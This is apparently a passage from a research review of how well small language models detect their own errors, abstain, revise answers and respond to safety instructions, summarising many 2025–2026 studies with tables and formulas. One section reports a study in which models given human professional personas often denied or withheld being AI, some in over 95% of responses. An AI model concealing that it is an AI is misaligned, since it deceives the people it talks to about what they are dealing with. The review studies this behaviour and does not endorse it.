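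Other recent measurements do show some effect of size. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) scores a model's uncertainty by comparing hedging with checking in its written reasoning. The score's AUROC was 0.77 for Qwen3-4B and 0.84 for the 120B model GPT-OSS. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that self-verification improved between Qwen models of 1.5B and 7B, but that an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was less reliable than its size would suggest. Size probably matters somewhat within a family, but is of little use for comparing models from different families.

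In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), models of all sizes typically stated a confidence of 80% to 100%. Larger models were better calibrated only because they were right more often, so their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size. Looking only at calibration could therefore mislead a developer into thinking that the larger models knew more about their own errors.

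Small models also seem to contain information about their errors that their stated confidence does not reflect. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3B to 9B parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. On the same questions, simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. If the information is already there, training might teach a small model to report it.

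### Acting on doubt

Small models seem to be particularly weak at doing something useful when they doubt an answer. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied five Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 14B and three of Google's Gemma 4 models. They searched the models' working on competition maths and science questions for nine expressions of doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". For each expression they sampled, they had the model continue eight times from that point, and eight more times from just before it with all nine expressions banned. The difference in the share of correct answers between the two sets measures how much the doubt helped.

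Even the small models often expressed doubt, but larger models benefited from it substantially more. The experiment tested each model only on problems it solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts, so the small models were not facing problems far beyond their ability. Doubt helped mainly when a model could already reach the right answer from that point. When it could not, telling it to double-check helped much less than giving it a relevant hint, and larger models generally made better use of hints too.

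Lee and colleagues conclude that small models recognise their uncertainty but cannot use it to make progress. Small models may instead be imitating expressions of uncertainty, writing "wait" at points where nothing is wrong. Counting these expressions doesn't show which explanation is right, and that matters because the first calls for better problem-solving and the second for better error detection.

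To abstain, a model has to recognise when it should not give a definite answer, but it does not have to correct one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not answer definitively. Some rest on false premises and others lack necessary information, such as a question about a dog's dose of medicine that gives the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Among Llama models of 8B, 70B and 405B parameters, size had almost no effect on how often they abstained when they should have.

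That average conceals opposite trends. More accurate models abstained more often on maths problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. The comparison starts at 8B, so it cannot rule out a threshold below that size. An 8B model judged whether each response counted as abstention. Its judgements were 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled, so the test could easily miss small differences.

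Training made a clearer difference than size. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their versions without it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) points out that this figure comes from only those two pairs. But Kirichenko and colleagues also followed an 8B model through post-training. Abstention improved overall, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, which rewarded answers that could be verified as correct, made abstention worse, as one would expect when answers are marked right or wrong.

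The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. Increasing the size of these models would not necessarily make them act on what they already detect.

### Responding to safety instructions

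In *Beyond Refusal*, Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions designed to draw out sensitive material: private facts about a person's identity, claims that damage someone's reputation, and dangerous falsehoods. They first prompted each model to be cautious, then ran a loop that checked its draft for sensitive passages, rewrote them and checked again. GPT-5's answers grew by 110 characters on average because it added explanations, while smaller and mid-sized models cut 50% to 73% of their text. Suleymanov and colleagues infer that the ability to rewrite safely emerges in large reasoning models.

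Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a small model, was among those that cut the most. The measurements for individual steps raise a more serious problem.

| Model | Measure | No protection | After the cautious prompt | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Length in characters | 1,202 | 1,446 | 1,393 |
| GPT-5 | Answers with sensitive material | 48% | 37% | 28% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Length in characters | 1,479 | 436 | 394 |
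| Llama-3.3-70B | Answers with sensitive material | 57% | 27% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Length in characters | 4,391 | 1,353 | 1,247 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Answers with sensitive material | 98% | 92% | 90% |

(These figures imply that GPT-5's answers grew by 191 characters, not 110.) In all three models, nearly all the change in length came from the cautious prompt, before any editing. The loop then made the answers slightly shorter, including GPT-5's. The contrast between rewriting and cutting therefore mostly reflects how differently the models responded to the prompt.

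That prompt instructed the models to reply that they lacked reliable information whenever their confidence was below 80%. The share of Llama 3.3's answers that reported insufficient information rose from 0% to 70.5%, so many of its short answers may result from following this instruction. Gemma-3-4B is a better example of a small model failing, because it lost more than 70% of its text and still included sensitive material in 90% of its answers.

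Size had no consistent effect on how much the whole procedure reduced sensitive material. In Gemma 3 models of 4B, 12B and 27B, the share of answers containing sensitive material fell by 8, 10 and 23 percentage points. But it fell by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Qwen3-235B. Larger models may be better at including useful information in answers that express ignorance. Suleymanov and colleagues read ten such answers from each of four models and found helpful context in eight from GPT-5, eight from Qwen3-235B, four from Llama-3.3-70B and three from Qwen3-8B. Ten answers per model are too few to show a difference between Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B.

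Size predicted even less in a test of whether models admit to being AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave 16 open models of 4B to 671B parameters a human role, such as a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, and asked how they had acquired their expertise. Without a human role, the models disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of responses. In the professional roles, the average fell to 36.2%. Microsoft's 14B phi-4 disclosed it in 61.4% of responses and Llama-3.3-70B in 4.0%. Across the 16 models, the rank correlation between size and disclosure was 0.24, which is not statistically significant.

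Comparisons between related models show this more clearly because they remove some of the differences in training. Gemma 3 disclosed in 34.7% of responses at 4B and 32.7% at 27B, and OpenAI's open models disclosed in 70.4% at about 20B and 64.6% at about 120B. But two versions of Qwen3-235B, which are the same size but were trained differently, disclosed in 73.0% and 24.4%.

This is compatible with a threshold for detecting errors, because every model Diep tested could say that it was an AI. The tests measured whether it would do so when its instructions discouraged it. The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. In a separate run with the neurosurgeon role, a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised disclosure only from 22.7% to 26.2%. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%.

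## When revising an answer helps: repairs, damage and the confidence signal required

A model that revises its answers will repair some wrong ones and spoil some right ones. Whether its score rises depends on how often it was right at first and on how well it checks. *The Calibration Floor* gives a formula for this trade-off, which shows how well a model must tell its wrong answers from its right ones for revision to raise its score.

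### Repairs against damage

Let a be the share of first answers that are right. Some rule, such as "revise if confidence is below 60%", picks the answers to revise. The result then depends on four rates:

- TPR (true positive rate), the share of wrong answers that the rule picks
- FPR (false positive rate), the share of right answers that it picks
- r, the repair rate: the share of picked wrong answers that revision makes right
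- d, the damage rate: the share of picked right answers that revision makes wrong

Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total. The rule picks a share TPR of them, and revision repairs a share r of those. Multiplying the three numbers gives the gain, and the same steps for the right answers give the loss:

net gain = (1 − a) × TPR × r − a × FPR × d

Revision therefore raises the score only if

TPR / FPR > (a × d) / ((1 − a) × r)

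Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and revising repairs 40% of its wrong answers but turns 90% of its right answers wrong. That damage rate is pessimistic.

| Answers revised | TPR | FPR | Points gained | Points lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 63.0 | −51.0 |
| Some | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 12.6 | −5.4 |
| Some, chosen better | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 6.3 | +0.9 |

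The required ratio is 63/12, or 5.25. The paper gives 2.10 for this case, which leaves out r. A rule that picks wrong answers three times as often as right ones still loses points, while one that picks them six times as often gains slightly. If confidence is unrelated to errors, the rule's ratio is 1.

A very cautious rule can exceed the required ratio and still achieve almost nothing, because it revises so few answers. The paper therefore defines a "calibration floor", the lowest AUROC at which the best cut-off gains at least one percentage point. In another example, a model is right 74% of the time, repairs 28% of its wrong answers and damages 96% of its right ones. With a confidence signal whose AUROC is 0.80, near the top of the published range for factual questions, this model would gain at most 0.26 percentage points.

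### The early evidence against self-correction

The formula helps explain a well-known negative result. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% for GPT-4 and from 62.0% to 43.5% for the 70B version of Llama 2. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a commonsense quiz fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

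Earlier studies had reported gains from similar methods, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. This sets FPR to zero in the formula. Right answers are never revised, so even a random second guess can only help. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers in this way, GPT-3.5's score rose to 89.7% on the same quiz.

They also found two less obvious sources of false gains. In one writing task, the request to revise contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When the first prompt included those instructions, the initial answers scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. Extra answers can also improve results without any criticism. Three copies of a model debated school maths problems, producing nine answers in all, and reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

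Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, and did not look for a size threshold. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) wrongly cites their work as showing that models below about 13B struggle to correct themselves. If anything, the results from Huang and colleagues show that being large was not enough for a model to correct itself in 2023.

### Starting accuracy and type of task

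In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted how often revision repaired or damaged answers in 29 open models, nearly all of them mid-sized or large. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Three of the results show how much starting accuracy matters.

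| Model and test | First accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school maths | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

The 70B model repaired the same share of its errors as the 8B model and damaged far fewer of its right answers, but revision still lowered its accuracy because it started with more than eight right answers for every wrong one. With the 8B model's repair and damage rates and a starting accuracy of 80%, accuracy would have fallen by 8.3 points.

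The 8B model's very large gain is suspicious, because many of Zhang's first scores on school maths look too low to reflect ability. For example, Qwen3-4B got 10.2%, while the related Qwen3.5-4B got 81.8% on the same test in *The Calibration Floor*. Answers that the scoring program could not parse may account for much of the difference.

In Zhang's results on the reading questions, revision did less harm to larger Qwen2.5 models, but size made little difference for Llama 3.1. Revision lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B by 8.5 points, the 14B model by 6.0 and the 32B model by 0.7, and did not change the 72B model's score. Llama 3.1 lost about one point at both 8B and 70B.

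The wording of the request mattered too. Zhang tried five versions on 11 models, holding their first answers fixed. All five lowered average accuracy on the reading questions, but a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Pushing the models harder to change their answers added more damage than repairs.

Zhang also trained simple classifiers to decide, from a model's first answer and its confidence, whether to revise. On the reading questions, this selection raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 86.0%, while revising every answer lowered it to 72.3%. Most gains were much smaller, with a median of half a point or less over the first answers on each of the three tests. On the cause-and-effect questions, the classifier for one 30B coding model missed a gain of almost 28 points that revising every answer would have produced. Zhang could not confirm that every classifier's test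 questions were separate from its training questions, so even the good results are provisional.

Revision works much better on tasks where a model can check an answer against explicit rules. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five recent models on satisfiability puzzles, which involve setting variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. It changed no more than 2.1% of any model's answers from correct to incorrect.

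On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, revision changed 12.75% of Claude Haiku's answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy each subtask's answers were to check. The average gain from revision tended to be larger on subtasks rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

A higher score after revision does not always mean that a model can check its work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku initially answered 11% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When it revised its answers, it changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5% of the questions and wrong answers to right ones on 11%, for a net gain of 2.5 percentage points. It lost more than three quarters of its original right answers, but it had so few that the repairs outnumbered the losses.

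### How unreadable answers imitate self-correction

Scoring programs usually look for a final answer in a set format and mark a response wrong if they find none. In the experiments behind *The Calibration Floor*, models sometimes ran out of space before writing the final line, or copied a placeholder such as "<answer>" from the instructions. If the revised response then gave the correct answer in the required format, it counted as a repair even when the first response had reached the same answer.

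The paper divides the change in score into a part from questions where the original and revised answers were both readable and a part from answers that became readable or unreadable. On a broad academic exam, the total gain for Qwen3.5 models seems to show that self-correction improves steadily with size.

| Model | Total change in points | From questions with two readable answers | From changes in readability |
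|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | +2.0 | −2.3 | +4.3 |
| 2B | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| 4B | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 |
| 9B | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |

But changes in readability account for about three quarters of the rise from 0.8B to 9B, and for nearly all of the gain at 4B and 9B. They can also make revision look harmful. With an early set of prompts, revision seemed to lower the 4B model's score on school maths by 6.8 points, because many of the revised answers were cut off. With better prompts, revision seemed to raise the score by 1.0 point. Readability accounted for almost all of the change in both cases.

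The division is not perfect, since a model may have changed its answer while also making it readable. As a check, the researchers took the reasoning the models had already written and forced them to finish with a valid letter or number. In the six cases where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, this closed between 55% and 85% of the gap between the total effect and the effect among readable answers. (The paper counts eight cases, but two fall below its own cut-off.) The 9B model's gain on the exam shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. Some of what remains may be real correction, or the forced ending may itself have helped.

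Revision also raised the exam scores of two large models, by 17.5 points for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra (550B parameters) and 27.5 points for Tencent's Hy3. None of either gain came from questions where both the first and revised answers were readable. These tests were less complete than the main ones, and many first answers were unreadable, perhaps because the models wrote more.

### Small models change too much, larger ones too little

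Excluding unreadable answers, the Qwen3.5 models differ sharply by size. Each cell below gives the share of readable answers that changed, followed by the net effect in points.

| Model | School science | School maths | Broad academic exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 17.2% / −4.7 | 4.5% / +1.0 | 19.9% / −2.3 |
| 2B | 7.5% / −5.3 | 15.5% / −2.3 | 7.4% / −2.3 |
| 4B | 0.3% / +0.3 | 0.3% / −0.3 | 0.0% / 0.0 |
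| 9B | 0.8% / −0.7 | 0.8% / +0.3 | 3.1% / +0.7 |

In five of the six cases at 0.8B and 2B, the models changed 7% to 20% of their answers and became less accurate. The 4B and 9B models changed at most about 3%, which barely affected their accuracy.

Revising only low-confidence answers could in principle help the small models, but their confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. The researchers tried five measures, including the probability that a model gave to its own answer and the confidence it stated in words. On school science, the best measure for the 0.8B model had an AUROC of 0.646, but needed 0.836 to gain one point. On the academic exam, the figures were 0.517 and 0.779. The 2B model came close on school maths, with 0.739 against a required 0.764, and with only 145 questions that shortfall could be due to chance. On the other two tests, the 2B model repaired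 so few errors that even revising only its wrong answers would not have gained it a point.

The larger models often had a usable confidence signal but almost nothing to gain from it. In 19 cases at 4B and above, selection could plausibly have added at most 3.6 points. Short trivia questions were a partial exception. On these, the 9B model changed 19% of its answers, and its best signal reached 0.767, above the 0.710 needed. But a selection rule fixed in advance gained only half a point on new questions and did not clearly beat choosing answers at random.

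The larger models may have rarely changed their answers partly because the instructions asked for a brief check without repeating the full working. When the researchers told the 4B model to work through each problem again, it changed 2% to 3% of its readable answers, but its accuracy still did not improve. The researchers had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and leaving it on might have made revision more effective.

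This looks like a threshold between 2B and 4B, but there is only one model at each size. A standard statistical analysis puts the odds of a changed answer about 16 times higher in the small pair. Its p-value is tiny because it counts thousands of answers as evidence about size. A stricter test uses the four models as the units, and since they can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, its p-value cannot be lower than 1/3. Google's Gemma 4 12B, from another family, offers some support, since it changed none of its readable answers on three tests. However, the researchers ran all the Qwen models in a compressed 4-bit form and did not test whether compression made the small ones less stable.

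### Errors that models fix only in other people's text

A low TPR can have two causes: a model may be unable to recognise an error, or it may not look for one. *Self-Correction Bench* tries to separate them by planting the same error in two places. In the simplest case, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. It appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The size of the blind spot is

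1 − (share corrected in its own text / share corrected in the user's text)

Across 14 models without special reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. In school maths, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65% of planted errors when they came from the user, but from only 2% when they were in its own text. It could evidently recognise many of the errors it left uncorrected.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. Prompting the model to look again mattered much more than its size. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3 models of 14B, 32B and 235B recovered from 12%, 5% and 33% of errors in their own text. With "Wait" added, they recovered from 87%, 79% and 86%.

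Training data probably explains why models need the prompt. In five widely used instruction datasets, the typical example contains no expression such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such expressions in one and 170 in the other. The fine-tuning that reduced the blind spot by 76% raised Llama-3.1-8B's recovery from errors in its own maths from 2% to 36%, but its recovery from the user's errors fell from 65% to 56%.

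These figures overstate how much a reminder would help in practice, because planted errors are often easier to spot than a model's own. Three models with 7B to 8B parameters corrected only 4% to 11% of their own real errors when these were presented as the user's. Looking again would therefore probably not have been enough to fix most of their mistakes.

The main tests also contain an error in every item, so they measure repairs but not damage. A model that rejected everything it had written would do well on them. Zhang found that stronger requests to change an answer do more harm than good, which is a reason to doubt that adding "Wait" to every response would raise accuracy overall.

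### Revising only for valid criticism

*Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?* (2026) tests whether models revise wrong answers and keep right ones when given a critique. It uses 969 science and commonsense questions, each with a written critique. The model received a valid critique explaining its mistake if its answer was wrong, or an invalid critique claiming a nonexistent mistake if its answer was right.

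The test summarises this with d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from research on perception:

d′ = Z(share revised after valid critiques) − Z(share revised after invalid critiques)

Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that revises equally often in both cases scores zero, whether it revises often or rarely.

| Model | First accuracy | Revised after valid critique | Revised after invalid critique | d′ |
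|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 47% | 99% | 82% | 1.55 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 59% | 99% | 87% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 69% | 96% | 52% | 1.65 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79% | 92% | 36% | 1.79 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72% | 93% | 38% | 1.82 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 78% | 64% | 10% | 1.64 |

The two smallest models gave up most of their right answers when told they were wrong. The share abandoned fell from 87% at 2B to 52% at 4B. Revision without outside criticism also became less harmful between these sizes, but both results come from the same Qwen3.5 models, so they are not independent evidence of a threshold. The 2B model was also worse than the 0.8B model at telling valid critiques from invalid ones. In a first trial with 150 questions, this ability, measured by d′, had risen smoothly with model size, but the pattern disappeared in the full set.

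A high d′ does not guarantee that criticism improves a model's accuracy. Even if every revision of a wrong answer produced the right one, Qwen3.5 9B would lose about 9 points on these questions, because it has many right answers and abandons over a third of them. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3.8B active parameters, has a lower d′ but would gain about 6 points under the same assumption, because it seldom abandons a right answer. The test uses an unusually high share of invalid critiques, one for every right answer, and with fewer of them the 9B model would also gain accuracy.

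Confidence protected right answers mainly in the largest Qwen model. After invalid critiques, the 9B model changed 22% of its right answers when its confidence had been above the median and 51% when it had been below. For the 0.8B model, the figures were 81% and 83%. Subject knowledge also seems to matter. Between 2B and 9B, d′ rose from 0.92 to 2.29 on science questions but only from 0.89 to 1.35 on commonsense questions. This fits the prerequisite argument, since judging a critique of a physics answer requires some knowledge of physics. However, the 9B model's science score is based on only 41 wrong answers.

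Another experiment kept the critiques the same but added the verdict of an invented panel of reviewers. When the panel voted five to two for the wrong course of action, Qwen3.5 9B's d′ fell from 1.53 to −0.10, so it no longer distinguished valid criticism from invalid. The d′ of the larger Qwen3.6 35B-A3B fell from 1.22 to 0.33. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the model least likely to revise in the main test, retained the most ability, with its d′ falling from 1.48 to 0.60.

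## Training small models to check and report on themselves

Most of the models in the tests so far had no special training in checking their own work. Several groups have tried to train models to do this by having them imitate good examples or by rewarding good results. The clearest failure is disposition distillation, in which Sadasivan tried to give small models habits such as checking their work and admitting uncertainty without being told to.

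### Disposition distillation

For each training example, Kimi K2.5 wrote a warm, eager answer, GLM-5 made it more rigorous, MiniMax M2.7 criticised the result, and GLM-5 put the answer into a standard format with honest statements of uncertainty. Sadasivan then fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 1,085 of these examples, using low-rank adapters.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the trained model scored 8.0 points lower than the untrained one when answers could run to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In the first test, which cut off every answer after 512 tokens, the model's score had risen by 15.3 points after training.

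| Model | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Programming, answers cut off at 512 tokens | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Programming, answers cut off at 1,024 tokens | 36.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Recovery after a correction | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Programming | 83.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Required facts in answers about French cooking | 45.2% | 37.9% |

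The extra space more than doubled the untrained model's score and hardly changed the trained model's, so the limit had mainly been cutting off the untrained model's answers. (Sadasivan blames the trained model's long reasoning, which doesn't fit these figures.)

Sadasivan calls the 0.6B model's empty revisions "self-correction theater". A second apparent gain, on 500 cases that called for awareness of uncertainty, also disappeared. Claude Opus 4.6 first graded the trained model 33.9 points higher than the untrained one, but the grading prompts differed and the grader treated hedging phrases as a sign of good calibration. With identical prompts, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the untrained one 12.39.

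The training data is a simpler explanation for the 1.7B model's loss of 15.8 points. In 89% of the examples, the teachers had written essays with headings instead of code, and the trained model wrote essays about programming when asked for programs. A larger model might well have learned the same habit from this data.

After training on the cooking examples, Gemma 4 E2B (about 2.3 billion effective parameters) included fewer of the right facts in its answers, even though the examples contained them. Sadasivan argues that the training mostly taught style, because the examples all shared one style while their facts varied. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by repeating the training with more varied styles.

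Sadasivan also tried two methods that do not change the model's weights. One weakened the attention heads that seemed most involved in a habit. None of the five attempts worked, and the only one that looked promising failed when repeated with another random seed.

The other method used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Gemma sounded confident in about 91% of both its correct answers about cooking (53 of 58) and its wrong ones (38 of 42), so its tone could not be used to tell them apart. Sadasivan trained the probe to predict correctness from Gemma's internal state at the end of each answer, so that software could add a hedge to doubtful answers. When trained on some of these 100 answers and tested on the rest, the probe had an AUROC of 0.683. On answers to 193 new prompts, its AUROC was 0.516, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

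Sadasivan concludes that the final internal state reflects the style of the answer rather than its truth, but the test is too weak to establish that. The probe was trained on only 100 answers, which is very few for a probe with many more inputs than that. The fresh prompts were also probably harder, since Gemma's share of correct answers fell from 58% to 28.5%. A probe on SmolLM2-1.7B did no better, but that model got only 9 of the 193 fresh prompts right, so there were very few correct answers to identify. Similar classifiers have done better in models of 3B to 9B.

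Sadasivan fine-tuned only three of the five models, and the tests covered only programming and French cooking. The experiments also did not include larger models or rewards for outcomes that a program could check. Sadasivan names such rewards as the one plausible option left.

### Planted errors

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, used a more direct method to teach self-correction. They inserted one to four errors into a fifth of their worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4-by-4 Sudokus, and followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. They trained three models of 1B to 1.5B parameters to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error, and compared each with a copy trained only on correct solutions.

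The training raised accuracy by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku it added about 10 points for the Qwen and Llama models and nothing for Gemma. The models were usually good at noticing planted errors, but much worse at noticing real errors in their twins' solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Real errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
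| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Noticing an error was often not enough to fix it. In multiplication, the Qwen model corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones. In a quarter of its failures, it wrote the same wrong step again.

The planted errors themselves were realistic. When Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 errors for a given multiplication step, the set included the exact error the model had made there at least 95% of the time. The difference probably lies in where the errors occur. A planted error can fall on a step the model finds easy, whereas a real one occurs where the model tends to go wrong, so the model may well go wrong again when it checks that step. Difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation, because Sudoku moves are easy to check and the Qwen model still noticed only 8% of the bad ones.

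Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches self-correction better because it trains a model on its own attempts. They did not run any reinforcement learning, so this remains a hypothesis.

Planted errors also failed to help a much larger model. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B to criticise and correct solutions to maths problems. Training on a large set of critiques of planted errors lowered its rate of correct final answers from 53.0% to 49.0%. The planted errors were mostly simple arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables, so they gave the model little practice with subtler mistakes. Small size is therefore probably not the main reason this kind of training fails.

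### Learning from successful corrections and critiques

A model can also learn from its own successful corrections. Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025), in *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, had two models answer factual questions and then propose corrections. They kept the corrections that turned a wrong answer into a right one, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. (In some versions, they also kept right answers that stayed right.)

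In Phi-3-mini's (3.8B parameters) best run, the accuracy of its first answers rose from 29.4% to 39.2%, and its corrected answers reached 39.4%. In one set of runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the accuracy of first answers rose from 21.2% to 24.4%, and corrected answers reached 23.2%. The Qwen model's corrected answers did not score higher than its first answers in any version.

The training mostly made the models better at answering, and there is little sign that it taught them to check. In another version of the experiment, the original Phi-3-mini gave the first answers and the trained model corrected them, which raised the score from 29.4% to 37.4%. The trained model may simply have known more of the answers. These scores are also probably somewhat too high, because they are the best from several rounds of training and were measured on only 500 questions.

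Critique training teaches a model to judge a whole solution. Tang and colleagues found that a model asked to criticise a wrong solution often approved it. So they showed the model a correct solution to the same problem while it wrote the critique, and kept only critiques whose corrections passed a further check by the model. After training, the model had to work without the correct solution.

This worked better than planted errors, and larger models scored higher afterwards. The second measure in the table combines how well a model finds the first error in wrong solutions with how well it accepts correct ones.

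| Model | Right answer after critique, before training | After training | Error-finding score, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not given | 41.7% | not given | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not given | 51.2% | not given | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.9% | 56.5% | 35.8 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 53.0% | 58.3% | 37.8 | 45.1 |

The gains at 72B were larger than those at 32B. The two smaller models have no scores from before training, so it is impossible to know whether they gained less or started lower. The much steeper rise in the error-finding score suggests that locating an error is harder for small models than producing a right answer.

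*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method and includes the missing baselines. Wang and colleagues had each model criticise its own solutions to maths problems, then trained it on the critiques that reached the right answer. As a control, they also trained each model on the same number of its own correct solutions. For two models, they then added reinforcement learning in which a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, scored whether the model's reflections were truthful, specific and useful. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of maths and science.

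| Model | Before training | Own correct solutions | Own critiques | Critiques, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 | not tried |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 47.2 | 46.1 | 47.3 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 | not tried |

Training on critiques alone did almost nothing for the 1.5B models, but added 3.2 points at 7B and 1.7 at 14B. Critiques may only start to help somewhere between 1.5B and 7B, and the gain may be smaller at 14B because there is less left to improve. Combining critiques with rewards raised DeepScaleR-1.5B by 3.5 points, so a 1.5B model can benefit from a different kind of training, though the 7B model gained almost twice as much from the combination.

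These scores measure how often the models solve problems, which reinforcement learning can improve without making the models better at checking their work. Wang and colleagues also report that a larger share of the models' reflections became "effective", but they count every reflection in a correct solution as effective, so that share can rise just because more solutions are correct.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

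Abstention is easier to reward than self-correction, because a program can recognise the words "I don't know". In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice medical questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned an amount r that they varied.

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. Its expected reward for answering is

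p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it should answer only if 2p − 1 is greater than r, or

p > (1 + r) / 2

When r is 0.3, for instance, the model should answer only if it is more than 65% likely to be right. Before training, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen3-4B got 67.5%. The results after training give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

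| Reward r | Answering pays above | Granite 2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

With the reward for abstaining (r) set to 0.3, Granite declined every question. Qwen, the larger model, cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell by almost 20 percentage points. Jha and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models respond better to rewards for abstaining.

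Another possible explanation is the reward itself. A model that could not tell which questions it would get right would score best by treating them all alike. At Granite's accuracy, answering everything would score an average of −0.06 points and declining everything would score 0.3. At Qwen's accuracy, answering everything would score 0.35. The same reward therefore favoured total abstention for Granite and answering for Qwen, regardless of how well either model could judge itself.

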